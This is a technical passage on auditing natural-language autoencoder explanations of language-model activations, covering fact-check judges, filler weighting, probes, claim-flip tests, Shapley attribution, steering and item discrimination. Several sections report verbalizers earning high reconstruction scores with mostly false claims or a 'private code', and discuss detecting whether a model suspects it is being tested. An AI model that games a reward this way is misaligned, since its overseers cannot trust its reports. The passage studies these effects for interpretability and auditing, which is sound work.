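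In the reruns, reinforcement learning raised assertion risk and token coverage by up to 11 points over their values after the supervised stage, even as the explanations became more useful for telling similar texts apart. Lek and colleagues combined assertion risk and writing defects into one index, which correlated with the fraction of variance explained at 0.78 for Qwen, 0.96 for Gemma and 0.90 for Apertus. These correlations are weaker evidence than they look because they come from successive checkpoints of a single run per model, and any two quantities that both rise during training will correlate. Lek and colleagues leave open whether better reconstruction must come with more false claims.

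A separate judge counts writing defects without access to the source text. It flags unclear wording, contradictions, and avoidable repetition or filler, and it must quote the exact words at fault. It found 2.45 defects per explanation for the released Qwen NLA and 1.63 for the rerun. Training with the standard recipe added 0.71 to 1.00 defects per explanation.

This check is the only part of the evaluation that directly penalizes filler, but it cannot do so reliably. The published count combines filler with the other defects. The judge also evaluates one explanation at a time, so it cannot detect repetition across explanations. "The last phrase is unfinished" seems like a reasonable observation in a single explanation, even though it appears in nearly all of them.

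### An autoencoder that starts from false statements

Lek and colleagues point to an earlier experiment on how much an NLA depends on the descriptions it starts from. The researchers trained NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 documents, a fifth of the number in the standard setup. They then had Claude Opus 4.8 split explanations of 1,000 new texts into claims and score each claim from 0 to 1 for truth. They told it to be generous with partial credit. With the usual starting descriptions, the average score fell from 21 percent after the supervised stage to 7.6 percent at the end of reinforcement learning.

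The researchers started a second NLA from deliberately false descriptions, asking Claude for nonsense that was related to the text but entirely untrue. For example, for an advertisement for a workshop on Latin American textile art, Claude wrote that the craft came from Portuguese fishing villages in the 14th century. After the supervised stage, this NLA explained 33 percent of the variance, compared with 61 percent for the normal one. By the end of training the two explained nearly the same amount, 68 and 70 percent, but only 0.7 percent of the second NLA's claims were true.

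An explanation can therefore get a high reconstruction score even when almost none of its claims are true. One possible reason is that the false descriptions still tended to quote the text's last word correctly, and the last word matters a great deal for reconstruction. When the researchers trained an NLA using only the final paragraph of each starting description, which covers the end of the text, it still reached 67 percent. The false claims may also have varied systematically with the topic, for example by naming the wrong king from the right dynasty, so the reconstructor could learn what they stood for. The experiment used one small model and does not show how much each factor contributed.

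The same researchers also tested how training affects pure filler by appending the sentence "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed" to every starting description. Reinforcement learning removed it completely within 100 steps, presumably because explanations have a length limit and a constant sentence uses up space without helping the reconstructor. The claim about an unfinished phrase probably survives training because it usually comes attached to a quotation of the last words, which the reconstructor needs.

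### Why the published rates don't line up

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found much higher rates of support for their Claude Opus 4.6 NLA, at least for broad claims. They used Claude Haiku 4.5 to extract verifiable claims, judge them and sort them by specificity. The source text supported 64 percent of claims about themes, 28 percent of claims that named an entity, and 24 percent of claims about details such as quotations. They also found that the overall rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training, whereas it rose in the other two studies.

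NLAs for larger models may confabulate less, but these figures can't establish it, because the studies differ in nearly every respect that affects the rate. Lek and colleagues count a claim against the explanation if the text doesn't settle it, whereas the Opus 4.8 judge in the false-start experiment had instructions to skip such claims. That judge could also give partial credit for a wrong king from the right dynasty, which a judge that has to choose one of three labels cannot do. The studies also use different source texts and different rules for splitting explanations into claims, and the previous section showed that splitting alone can move a rate from 0 to 67 percent.

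Figures for a single model show how large these effects might be. Lek and colleagues report that 92.6 percent of claims from the released Qwen2.5-7B NLA lack support. Dingeto audited a released verbalizer for the same model and layer and reports a false-claim rate of 74.7 percent for randomly sampled explanations. The 18-point difference is much larger than the reported effect of training. Agreement between figures doesn't mean much either. The 7.6 percent from the false-start experiment implies that about 92 percent of claims are false, which is almost the same as Lek and colleagues' figure for Qwen, but it comes from a different NLA and a more lenient judge.

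Comparisons within one study are more trustworthy because the judge, prompt and texts stay the same. In Dingeto's study, using a truth judge to choose the best of five explanations lowered the false-claim rate only from 74.7 to 68.8 percent. Dingeto concludes that mostly true explanations are too rare among the samples for selection to find them. To compare two studies, researchers would need to run the same judge on both sets of explanations and measure its errors with planted claims.

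### Filler scores better than information

The two claim types in the constructed example of 100 activations show that the method's main weakness would remain even with a perfect judge.

| Claim type | Asserted | Supported | Precision | True of how many of the 100 activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: concerns Korean history | 30 | 24 | 0.80 | 34 |
| B: last phrase is unfinished | 90 | 81 | 0.90 | 90 |

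Ranking the claim types by precision is misleading because it ignores how often each type is true anyway, which the last column shows. The filler, type B, ranks first, but a verbalizer that asserted it at random would still be right 90 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for type A.

The precision over both types is 105 out of 120, or 87.5 percent. If the verbalizer stopped mentioning Korean history, precision would rise to 90 percent, but the explanations would become useless for finding Korean texts. The Sillok claim also gets a precision score of 0, although it helped to identify the topic.

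### Giving trivial and repeated claims less weight

Researchers who fact-check chatbots have run into the same problem, and several have proposed weights. *Core* has the most direct remedy. It starts with a list of "bleached" claims that are true of almost anything in the domain, such as "this person exists" for biographies. An entailment model then estimates how probable each real claim *c* is, given each bleached claim *h*, and the weight is the lowest resulting surprise:

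w(c) = min over h of −log P(c | h)

With base-2 logarithms, a claim with a probability of 0.9 has a weight of 0.15 bits, and one with a probability of 0.01 has a weight of 6.6 bits. *Core* then selects the set of claims with the highest total weight in which no claim entails another. This removes paraphrases, and an extra rule removes anything that a bleached claim entails. *Core* keeps a whole claim instead of its parts if the whole claim's weight exceeds the sum of the parts' weights. The final score is the ordinary precision of the remaining claims.

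To test this, the researchers trained Mistral-7B, a small open model, to write biographies full of trivial truths. FActScore gave these biographies 83.0 percent, compared with 54.0 percent for the model's normal ones. When *Core* was applied first, the trivial biographies scored 36.2 percent and the normal ones 49.6 percent. The score for biographies that kept repeating easy facts fell from 78.0 to 21.9 percent.

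The method should carry over to activation explanations, although somebody would have to write the bleached claims, and filler that nobody thought of could go undetected. The response table offers an alternative, because its truth columns show how common each claim is. Denamganaï's score, −log μ(c), turns that share into a weight. Type A, true of 34 percent of activations, gets 1.56 bits and type B gets 0.15. Type B makes up 75 percent of the assertions but only 23 percent of the total weight, and the weighted precision is 82 percent. If the verbalizer dropped type A, weighted precision would rise to 90 percent, while the supported bits would fall from about 50 to 12. Detecting omissions therefore requires counting the supported bits as well.

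A weight also does not change the score of a single claim type, because it multiplies both the number of supported assertions and the total number of assertions. Type B still has a precision of 0.90 and type A still has 0.80. Weights help to score whole explanations, but they do not show which claims are informative.

Other methods weight claims by importance, which is not the same as informativeness. Wanner and colleagues have a language model label each claim as vital, okay or less important for answering the user's question, and count only the vital ones. They tested the method on answers in which they had falsified the key fact. For questions with a single answer, FActScore fell 6 points, from 82.6 to 76.6 percent, while precision on the vital claims fell 24 points, from 72.8 to 48.7 percent. The method helped much less for open-ended requests such as "tell me about George Washington",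 where precision on the vital claims fell 7 points and FActScore fell 5. An activation explanation resembles an answer to an open-ended request, since nobody has asked the verbalizer a question. An auditor with a specific question, such as whether the model suspects a test, could use the labels, but a claim's label would then depend on the auditor's question.

*MAD-Fact* (2025) gives a claim more weight the more often it appears in several strong models' answers to the same question. This could easily backfire for activation explanations. If five models described the same Korean passage, all five might mention the unfinished phrase, which would then receive the highest weight. Their agreement would show that the claim is obvious, but we would need to check it against other texts to learn whether it is informative.

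### Supported by the text but missing from the activation

Some fact-checking methods also penalize omissions. *Beyond Precision* (2026), for example, weights the facts in the reference material by relevance and salience and measures how many of them an answer covers. This makes sense for a chatbot that has the material available, but a verbalizer has only one activation and is correct to omit any fact that the model no longer carries there.

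The same gap affects claims that pass the check. If a verbalizer uses general knowledge to correctly guess a date that the activation doesn't hold, the judge will find the date in the source text and mark the claim as supported.

A linear probe can help to detect such guesses. It multiplies each number in the activation *h* by a learned weight, adds the results and a constant *b*, and uses the function σ to turn the total into a probability between 0 and 1:

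p(fact | h) = σ(w · h + b)

Researchers fit the weights on activations for which they know the answer, then test the probe on activations from other texts. This test is essential because a probe fitted to only 100 activations, each containing thousands of numbers, can nearly always reproduce their labels perfectly, even if the labels are random. Type A would therefore need far more than the 34 positive examples in the constructed table.

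Leaks between texts are easy to overlook. As a control, Dingeto scored probes against activations that were meant to come from the wrong documents, but accuracy was 0.163, which is above chance. The control had shifted the data by only one row, and neighbouring rows often came from two positions in the same document. Shifting the data by half the dataset brought accuracy down to chance.

With this corrected, Dingeto's probes for the released Qwen verbalizer recovered specific facts with about 6 percent accuracy, adjusted for chance. For the gist of the text, the figure was about 18 percent from a single position and up to 50 percent from an average over positions. Accuracy on specific facts stayed the same from layer 16 to layer 27. The higher accuracy for gist fits well with the higher rate of support for themes in Anthropic's results, since a verbalizer that can read the theme but not the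 name has to guess the name.

Combining a probe with the source check gives four cases.

| | Probe finds the fact | Probe does not find it |
|---|---|---|
| Source text supports the claim | The verbalizer could have read it from the activation | The verbalizer may have guessed, or the probe may have missed it |
| Source text does not support it | Possibly an inference or plan, like the rabbit rhyme, or a mistake by the probe | Probably invented |

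The right-hand column needs caution, because a linear probe detects only what a weighted sum of the activations can recover. Dingeto took 316 false claims whose true values were single tokens and checked whether the model's output layer ranked the true value among its top 50 candidates. The true value was in the top 50 for 0.6 percent of the claims at the layer the verbalizer reads, and for 10.1 percent by layer 27. The probe stayed at around 5 percent throughout. Some facts are therefore available to the model in a form this probe misses.

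A probe can also succeed without detecting what it was meant to detect. If most texts about the Joseon dynasty in the training data mention a king, a probe for "mentions a king" may only be detecting the dynasty. A fair test would use only texts about that dynasty, some that mention a king and some that don't.

Dingeto also used probes to check explanations claim by claim. In the synthetic stories, a program compared each stated detail with the probe's reading and flagged a conflict only when the probe's confidence exceeded 90 percent. Of 1,200 claims about details that the activation could have contained, 733 were false. The program flagged 27 of these and no true claims. It missed the rest mainly because the details had faded too much from the activation for the probe to reach that confidence.

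Dingeto retrains the target model so that chosen facts stay readable. The method, RECAP, attaches small linear predictors to a hidden layer during training and adds their errors to the model's usual loss. Dingeto applied it to 64 common words in Pythia-160M, a small open model. A new probe then scored the verbalizer's claims about which of those words had recently occurred. The probability that the probe scored a randomly chosen true claim higher than a randomly chosen false one was 0.965 with retraining and 0.823 without, compared with 0.5 for random guessing.

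The improvement is large but limited to the chosen words. For words outside that set, a similar test with planted false words gave 0.66 with retraining and 0.70 without, so retraining didn't help. After 250 steps of ordinary fine-tuning without the extra predictors, the probes had also lost most of their advantage on the chosen words. The method requires deciding in advance which facts matter and keeping the extra predictors for them during training, so it doesn't help an auditor who receives a finished model and doesn't yet know what to look for.

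A claim can pass both checks and still describe something that has little effect on the model. When Dingeto altered the activation at the layer where the chosen words were readable, the model's behaviour barely changed.

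## Editing or deleting a claim and measuring what changes

To test whether a reconstruction depends on a claim, researchers change the claim, leave the rest of the explanation alone and run the reconstructor again to see how much the score changes. Comparing the claim with the source text shows only whether it is true. Researchers can run the test even on a claim that nobody can check, such as "the model suspects a test". A large change in the score doesn't show that the claim is true, though, and a claim that carries information may change the score only slightly.

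### Deleting, masking and flipping

Researchers can delete a claim, mask it with neutral placeholder text, or flip it to a false alternative. The table shows each edit applied to the claim "The content concerns Joseon dynasty historical records".

| Edit | Claim after the edit | What stays the same | What else may move the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete | (nothing) | The wording of the other claims | The explanation gets shorter and later claims move forward |
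| Mask | The content concerns (blank) | Sentence structure and rough length | The text looks unlike anything in the reconstructor's training data |
| Flip | The content concerns Goryeo dynasty historical records | Length, grammar and the kind of fact | The new claim adds false information of its own |

Deleting a claim shows how much worse the reconstruction gets without it. Flipping a claim compares it with one particular alternative, so the result depends on which alternative the editor chooses. If "Joseon dynasty" is changed to "Goryeo dynasty", the Korean dynasty before it, the claim still points to Korean history. Changing it to "Tang dynasty" would point to China and would probably lower the score more. Wrong content can also do more harm than missing content. In a test on the Gemma-3-12B NLA, replacing paragraphs with ones from an unrelated explanation raised the reconstruction error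 more than deleting them did.

Filler might look unimportant when it is deleted but important when it is flipped. Most texts in the training data break off mid-phrase, so a reconstructor can default to an unfinished phrase, and deleting "the last phrase is unfinished" should change little. Flipping it to "the last phrase is complete" could change the reconstruction a lot, because complete phrases are rare (10 of the 100 activations in the constructed table). Nobody appears to have tested this, but it is a good reason to try both edits on claims that are nearly always true.

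### The grounding formula

Dingeto uses flips and scores each reconstruction by its direction:

r̃ = (cos(ĥ, h) − floor) / (1 − floor)

Here cos(ĥ, h) is the cosine similarity between the reconstruction and the true activation, which is 1 when they point the same way. The floor is the average cosine similarity between reconstructions and mismatched activations. With a floor of 0.20, a cosine of 0.84 becomes a score of 0.80. For the released Qwen2.5-7B NLA, the floor was −0.001, so the rescaling makes almost no difference. A claim that improved only the reconstruction's length would not raise the score, because cosine similarity ignores length.

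As before, a claim's grounding is the drop in this score after a flip, and the claim counts as grounded if the drop exceeds a threshold τ.

In one of Dingeto's synthetic stories, for example, Mia is in a forest with a compass before the point where Dingeto read the activation. After that point, she juggles and finds a bead. The verbalizer wrote that Mia was at the market with a mirror, and that she later painted and found a shell. This explanation scored 0.94.

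| Claim | True? | Drop after the flip | Grounded at τ = 0.05? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The story is about Mia | Yes | 0.01 | No |
| She is at the market | No | 0.10 | Yes |
| She carries a mirror | No | 0.11 | Yes |
| She goes on to paint | No | 0.14 | Yes |
| She finds a shell | No | 0.00 | No |

Flipping "market" to another place lowered the score from 0.94 to 0.84. The only true claim is ungrounded and three of the four false ones are grounded, the pattern Dingeto calls a private code. Swapping in a separately trained reconstructor helps confirm a private code, as the section on differential item functioning explains. The test does detect true claims when the target model keeps the story's details readable. Dingeto retrained a target model with RECAP to do this, and the explanation of the same story got Mia, the forest and the compass right. Flipping any one of them lowered the score by 0.32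 or 0.33.

### Anthropic's deletion test

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted claims one at a time from explanations by the Claude Opus 4.6 NLA and measured how much the squared error rose. Deleting true claims raised the error more than deleting false ones. Among the false claims, deleting those related to the text raised the error more than deleting unrelated ones. Both trends were noisy, and they conclude that the reconstructor provides only weak evidence of whether any single claim is true.

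A trend can be clear on average and still be nearly useless for judging a single claim. Suppose deleting a true claim raises the error by 0.03 on average and deleting a false one raises it by 0.02, each with a standard deviation of 0.03. With 500 claims of each kind, the gap between the averages is about five standard errors, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. But if the effects follow a normal distribution and we pick one true and one false claim at random, the true claim has the larger effect only 59 percent of the time.

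Šekrst and Geld argue that the trends reflect closeness to the source text rather than truth. If the score measured truth, it would treat related and unrelated false claims alike. True claims score higher because they are, on average, the closest to the text. The flat rate of false claims during training fits this reading, since a reward that reliably favoured true claims should have made false ones rarer. They also point out that every deleted claim was about the input text, so the test gives no evidence about claims such as "the model is deciding to soften bad news".

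### An audit of 1,517 claims

Dingeto ran the flip test on a larger scale with the released Qwen2.5-7B NLA and ordinary web text. One language model picked the specific claims that seemed most salient, and Gemma-4-12B, an open model, wrote a flip for each. The explanations scored 0.84 on average, but very few of the 1,517 claims were grounded.

| Threshold τ | Grounded share | 95% interval | Approximate number of claims |
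|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 4.2% | 3.2–5.2% | 64 |
| 0.05 | 2.1% | 1.5–2.9% | 32 |
| 0.10 | 1.6% | 1.0–2.2% | 24 |

Random noise is unlikely to have produced these few. Dingeto estimated the noise from flips that carry no grounding signal. In 95 percent of those, the score moved by no more than 0.017, which is below the lowest threshold. Spurious drops of more than 0.02 occurred about 2 times in 10,000, so we would expect fewer than one among 1,517 claims.

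The test probably misses many grounded claims, so Dingeto treats the shares as lower bounds. In a control, Dingeto appended topics to the explanations and ranked them by score. This recovered a topic known to be in the activation only 28 percent of the time, before correcting for chance. If the flip test were equally insensitive, the real share at the middle threshold would be 7.5 percent instead of 2.1. This estimate is rough because the control used topics and the audit used specific facts. Still, the test would have to be far less sensitive than this for most of the claims to be grounded.

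A low share is also partly to be expected, because about three quarters of the claims in this NLA's explanations are false and probes found few specific facts in the activations. The reconstruction can hardly depend on the true value of a fact if neither the explanation nor the activation contains it.

To find out what the score of 0.84 does depend on, Dingeto transformed whole explanations.

| Change to the explanation | Score |
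|---|---|
| None | 0.84 |
| Paraphrase | 0.75 |
| Mask function words such as "the" and "of" | 0.72 |
| Replace words with synonyms | 0.70 |
| Shuffle the words | 0.32 |
| Mask content words | 0.04 |

Dingeto concludes that the score depends on the gist of the explanation and not on its specific wording. The claim about wording is well supported. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues similarly found that paraphrasing their explanations, shuffling the bullet points or translating the text into French lowered the FVE only slightly. But the table can't be used to separate the effect of the gist from that of specific facts, because a good paraphrase keeps both and masking every content word removes both. The evidence that specific facts matter little comes from the flips.

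In another of Dingeto's controls, the reconstructor received, instead of the explanation, the source text that had produced the activation, and it scored only 0.27. Dingeto attributes part of the gap, though not most of it, to the reconstructor's specialization in text that reads like an explanation. When the score falls after any edit, some of the drop may therefore come from the text reading less like a typical explanation rather than from missing information.

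### Edits that change too much

Flipping a claim measures its effect only if the edit changes nothing else. Dingeto compared two language models as editors and counted an edit as valid if it met this condition and flipped exactly one claim. A closed model's edits were valid 68.4 percent of the time, and Gemma-4-12B's 99.3 percent. Most of the invalid edits also rewrote text around the claim. These extra changes inflated apparent grounding about sevenfold, enough to make a real share of 2 percent look like 14 percent. Dingeto withdrew some earlier results because about a third of the flips behind them were contaminated in this way. The 1,517-claim audit uses only Gemma-4-12B as the editor, with a validity check on each edit.

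A capable editor can easily end up changing more than one claim. Suppose an explanation mentions "Joseon dynasty records" and, in the next sentence, "King Jungjong". If the editor changes only Joseon to Goryeo, the explanation contradicts itself, because Jungjong was a Joseon king. An editor who wants the text to be consistent will change the king too, and the resulting drop then reflects both claims. To measure a single claim, it is better to change only that claim and leave the contradiction in. A researcher who wants to know how much the two claims matter together should change both on purpose and report having done so.

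Denamganaï describes edits with two quantities. Surface displacement is the share of the text that changed, and truth displacement is how much of what the text asserted stopped being true. A paraphrase has high surface displacement and zero truth displacement. A good flip changes very few words and makes one claim false. Swapping words mechanically controls only surface displacement, because the new word may leave the claim true, as when "ruler" replaces "king".

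A program can measure how much an edit changes the wording, but a judge has to assess whether the result is true. When Denamganaï wrote false accounts of conversations, a program first confirmed that the new content words did not occur in the conversation. A judge then had to prefer the true account in both orders of presentation. Flips of true claims could go through the same checks. If a claim is already false, flipping it only replaces one falsehood with another, and the drop shows whether the reconstructor responds to the difference between them.

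Masking a claim avoids having to find a good alternative to it. Dingeto replaced each claim's words with neutral filler text, rescored the explanation and compared the results with those from valid flips. Masking almost always lowered the score more for claims that were grounded under the flip test than for ungrounded ones. The agreement was 0.997, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Masking needs no language model to write the edit and only one extra run of the reconstructor per claim, so it makes sense as a first pass over a large set of explanations. The agreement doesn't validate either test, because both use the same reconstructor, and a claim that doesn't affect its output will look ungrounded under both.

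### Why an informative claim can have a small effect

The simplest reason is repetition, as in the explanation that mentions the Joseon dynasty twice. Explanations seem to contain a lot of redundant text. In an experiment with NLAs for Qwen3-8B, a small length penalty during training shortened the explanations by 28 percent without lowering the FVE.

The reconstructor may also fail to respond to a claim that should matter. Denamganaï conjectures that texts differing in a single claim lead to nearly the same reconstruction, because training never requires the NLA to rule out a similar but false account. Better training would not fully solve this. Lek and colleagues point out that two explanations can fit quite different sets of activations and still receive the same best possible reward, because the reconstructor has to return a single vector.

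A flip test that compares single reconstructions can miss a claim that carries information, as a toy case with two-number activations shows. Explanation A fits the activations (1, 0) and (−1, 0) equally well, and explanation B fits (0, 1) and (0, −1) equally well. The best single guess for either explanation is the average of its two activations, (0, 0), which has a squared error of 1. Changing the claim that separates A from B would change every activation the explanation fits but would leave the reconstruction unchanged. Lek and colleagues address this with Flow-NLA, which models the whole distribution of activations that fit an explanation. A flip test based on that distribution could detect the difference.

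A claim's position in the explanation also matters. The Gemma-3-12B NLA nearly always writes three short paragraphs, the last of them about the final token. Deleting the last paragraph raised the reconstruction error far more than deleting the other two together. The layout probably comes from the starting descriptions, since Fraser-Taliente and colleagues told Claude to finish each one by describing the very end of the text. Much of the information useful for reconstruction also seems to be about the end of the text. The NLA from the previous section that trained on final paragraphs alone explained 67 percent of the variance, compared with 70 percent for the normal one.

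The pattern may not hold everywhere. In a sentence-by-sentence test of the Qwen2.5-7B NLA on school mathematics problems, the first sentence mattered most for reconstruction. Checking the pattern for each NLA and type of text would be safest.

When the last paragraph of an explanation dominates the score, it can hide the value of a theme stated earlier. One of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' example texts breaks off at "the Annals of the Jos". If the final paragraph quotes those words, the dynasty can already be identified from them. An earlier claim about Joseon records would be true and useful to a reader, but deleting it might barely change the score.

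Filler can also seem informative when it shares a sentence with an informative claim. For example, "The last phrase is unfinished" usually appears in the same sentence as a quotation of the last words. If an editor deletes the whole sentence, the score falls because the quotation is gone, but the drop is attributed to the filler. The editor should delete only the remark about the phrase and keep the quotation.

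### Removing claims together

Deleting several claims at once shows whether they repeat each other. Suppose an explanation contains two claims about the Joseon dynasty, one remark about an unfinished phrase, and other text that we never delete. The scores below are made up.

| Claims removed | Score | Drop |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | – |
| "Joseon dynasty historical records" | 0.79 | 0.01 |
| "A formal chronicle of the Joseon court" | 0.78 | 0.02 |
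| "The last phrase is unfinished" | 0.80 | 0.00 |
| Both Joseon claims | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| All three | 0.50 | 0.30 |

At a threshold of 0.05, removing one claim at a time would classify all three as ungrounded, and the Joseon claims would seem hardly more informative than filler. But removing both Joseon claims together causes a drop of 0.30, ten times the sum of their separate drops.

To divide that loss between the claims, we can remove them one after another in every possible order and average each claim's drop. The result is known in game theory as the Shapley value:

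φ(c) = average over all orders of (score just before removing c − score just after)

In this example, only the order of the two Joseon claims matters. Deleting "historical records" first lowers the score by 0.01. Deleting it after "court chronicle" lowers the score from 0.78 to 0.50, a drop of 0.28, so its average drop is 0.145. For "court chronicle", the drops are 0.02 and 0.29, which average 0.155. The two averages add up to the joint loss of 0.30, and the filler still gets 0.

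Averaging also corrects overcounting. A first name and a surname may help only when both are present. If removing either one or both lowers the score by 0.20, the two separate drops add up to 0.40, twice the real loss. Averaging assigns 0.10 to each name.

This requires more runs of the reconstructor. An explanation with ten claims has 1,024 possible subsets, though a few dozen random orders would usually give a fair estimate. Removing every claim of one type in a single edit would take fewer runs, and the response table already groups equivalent claims. That edit would remove both Joseon claims together, provided the researchers had recorded both as identifying the dynasty.

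An explanation with most of its claims missing is unlike the reconstructor's training data, so the later removals in each order may lower the score for that reason alone. Removing an equal amount of known filler would measure this effect. No order of removal helps if the reconstructor doesn't use a claim at all, as in the two-number example.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues and Dingeto edited claims only one at a time. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also had explanations rewritten to be coherent, which removed contradictory claims, and the FVE fell substantially. Some of the contradictory claims must have been false, since they can't all be true. The drop fits the idea that claims with little effect on their own can matter as a group, although the rewriting changed other things too.

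### Testing an edit on the target model

A drop in the reconstruction score concerns the reconstructor. To learn whether an edit means anything to the target model, researchers can steer that model with the difference Δ between the edited and original reconstructions. They rescale Δ and add it to the model's real activation *h*:

h → h + α‖h‖ · Δ/‖Δ‖

The number α sets the length of the added vector relative to the activation. At α = 0.25, the vector is a quarter as long as the activation. The formula first scales Δ to a length of one, which discards the size of the difference between the two reconstructions. An edit that barely changes the reconstruction, and so counts as ungrounded, can therefore still add a vector of the full length set by α.

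In the rabbit experiment, steering with α = 0.5 or more stopped Claude Opus 4.6 from ending the second line with "rabbit". But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues count the steering as successful only about half the time, and some endings were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". When they replaced the activation outright with the edited reconstruction, the rhyme did not change. The same replacement worked consistently on Claude Haiku 3.5, with an NLA trained at the layer where earlier research had located the rhyme plan.

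This is evidence about the rabbit theme as a whole. The edit also changed "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", so we can't tell which claim mattered. Because the edited text contained the word "mouse", the push may simply have made the model more likely to write that word.

The reward experiment avoids this second problem, because the edit changed "reward" to "penalty" while the measured outcome was whether Claude Opus 4.6 gave an odd or an even number. The researchers averaged the difference over five explanations of one token in the system prompt and repeated the procedure ten times. The model gave odd numbers more often than it did after a random push, and every answer was still a number. But its behaviour in this setting depends on small details of the prompt, and the experiment does not seem to replicate through Anthropic's public interface. Šekrst and Geld add that the push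 carries the content of the edit into the model. The model may respond as it would to a prompt that announced a penalty for even numbers, whatever the original activation contained.

Vitenko (2026) ran a more controlled test in *VERS*, training an NLA for Qwen3-1.7B, a small model that reasons at length before it answers. At paragraph breaks in 200 correct solutions, Vitenko replaced the last paragraph of each explanation, which predicts what comes next, with one of two versions. The "doubt" version predicted a sentence like "Wait, let me double-check that", and the "continue" version predicted the next step of the derivation. Vitenko then applied one weak push (α = 0.25) and let the model write 60 more tokens. The table shows how often the model's next paragraph opened with doubt.

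| What the model had originally done after the break | No push | Random push of the same length | Push from the "continue" version | Push from the "doubt" version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gone on normally | 8.8% | 6.5% | 6.5% | 35.1% |
| Written "Wait" | 96.5% | 94.1% | 74.2% | 96.7% |

Each edit moved the model in the direction its text described. Compared with a random vector, the doubt edit added about 29 percentage points of doubt at ordinary breaks, and the continue edit removed about 20 points before "Wait". Vitenko kept the push weak because stronger pushes suppressed doubt regardless of the edit's text.

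The results are weaker as evidence about the original explanations. Vitenko used the same two replacement paragraphs everywhere and did not test whether they would work without an explanation around them. They might, given that this NLA reached an FVE of only 0.30 on reasoning text, compared with 0.63 on web and chat text, and that an explanation Vitenko prints quotes a sentence the model never wrote. Vitenko also averaged the continue edit over 35 breaks in a single solution and added the result throughout the model's reasoning on other problems. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, this shortened the output by 45.8 percent and lowered accuracy by 0.82 points. Averages from other solutions and breaks pointed in nearly the same direction, as we would expect if the replacement paragraph caused most of the change, though averaging also removes differences between explanations.

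An easy control to add, missing here, would be to build the same push from the two replacement paragraphs alone, or from the explanation of an unrelated activation. If that worked equally well, the edit would show that the reconstructor can turn English into a useful push, but would give no reason to believe the verbalizer's explanation. Filler could pass a steering test in the same way. Changing "the last phrase is unfinished" to "the last phrase is complete" might well make a model start a new sentence, even though the original claim fits 90 of the 100 activations in the constructed table.

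## Item discrimination: does the claim tell activations apart?

The remark about the unfinished phrase passes a fact-check and might also pass an edit test, but it fits nearly every other activation too. Researchers can see this only by comparing activations. Examiners have the same problem with test questions, or items. If strong and weak students answer a question correctly equally often, the answers don't help the examiner find the strong students, even if the question is sound. An item's discrimination is how well it separates such groups, and examiners measure it with a difference, a correlation or the slope of a curve.

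### The upper-lower index

The difference, known as D, is the easiest to compute. Gordon (1976), in *A Comparison of Three Bases for Determining Item Discrimination*, describes the usual procedure. The examiner forms an upper and a lower group of equal size from the students' total scores and counts the correct answers in each:

D = (R₁ − R₂) / f

R₁ is the number of correct answers in the upper group, R₂ the number in the lower group, and f the size of one group. D runs from −1 to +1. Many examiners use the top and bottom 27 percent of students, a compromise because larger groups give steadier figures but more extreme groups give a sharper contrast. *Item Discrimination Indices* cites the educational researcher R. L. Ebel, who regarded values of 0.4 and above as high and those below 0.2 as low.

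*A Rationale for Evaluation of Item Discrimination Statistics* (Findley, 1954) gives a mathematical justification for relying on such a simple difference. Counting pairs shows why it works. If every upper student is paired with every lower student, the item ranks a pair correctly when only the upper student answers it correctly, and wrongly when only the lower student does. D equals the share of pairs ranked correctly minus the share ranked wrongly.

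In the constructed table of 100 activations, the two groups can be the activations whose explanations assert a claim and those whose explanations don't. For type A, "the text concerns Korean history", the claim is true for 24 of the 30 activations in the first group and 10 of the 70 in the second, so D = 0.80 − 0.14 = 0.66. Pairing each activation in the first group with each in the second gives the same result. Of the 2,100 pairs, the claim is true only for the activation from the first group in 1,440 and only for the one from the second in 60. The difference is 1,380, or 66 percent of all pairs.

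For type B, "the last phrase is unfinished", D = 0.90 − 0.90 = 0. In 81 of the 900 pairs, the claim is true only where it is asserted, and in another 81 it is true only where it is omitted, so the two counts cancel.

An examiner would normally split the table the other way, by what is true of the activation, and then compare the verbalizer's responses. The verbalizer mentions Korean history for 24 of the 34 texts that concern it and for 6 of the other 66, which gives D = 0.71 − 0.09 = 0.62. The two versions are close here, but they can differ greatly for rare claims. Suppose 10 of 1,000 activations encode a suspicion that the model is being tested, and the verbalizer reports that suspicion for 9 of those 10 and for 99 of the other 990. D is 0.90 − 0.10 = 0.80 when the table is split by truth, but only 0.08 when it is split by assertion, because just 9 of the 108 reports are correct. An auditor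 deciding whether to believe a report needs the second figure.

Fixed groups such as the top and bottom 27 percent also limit how high D can go for rare claims. In a sample of 100, even a perfect claim that is true of eight activations can reach a D of at most 8/27, or 0.30, which is below Ebel's threshold for a high value. Splitting by assertion removes this limit.

### Correlating a claim with the other claims

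A correlation uses the whole table at once. For two yes-or-no columns, the formula is:

φ = (ad − bc) / √((a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d))

The letters *a* to *d* stand for the four counts in a claim's row of the table, from left to right. The table below also lists the information scores from the earlier section.

| Claim type | D, split by assertion | Correlation φ | Information |
|---|---|---|---|
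| A: concerns Korean history | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.29 bits |
| B: last phrase is unfinished | 0 | 0 | 0 bits |

All three measures agree that type B is uninformative, although its precision was higher than type A's.

Examiners don't know each student's true ability, so they use the score on the whole test in its place. *Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?* (Säuberli, Frassinelli and Plank, 2025) defines discrimination as the correlation between a person's score on the item and their score on the entire test, and adds that an item with low discrimination may need to be removed. The total includes the item itself, which raises the correlation. The item-rest correlation avoids this by leaving the item out of the total.

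In a candidate table, the items are the claims of one explanation, and the test-takers are the candidate activations it might describe. Suppose an explanation makes five claims and there are eight candidates. A candidate's rest score for the claim under test is the number of the other four claims that fit that candidate.

| Candidate | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
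| Rest score | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Is the claim true? | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | No | No |

The item-rest correlation is:

r = (M₁ − M₀) / s × √(p(1 − p))

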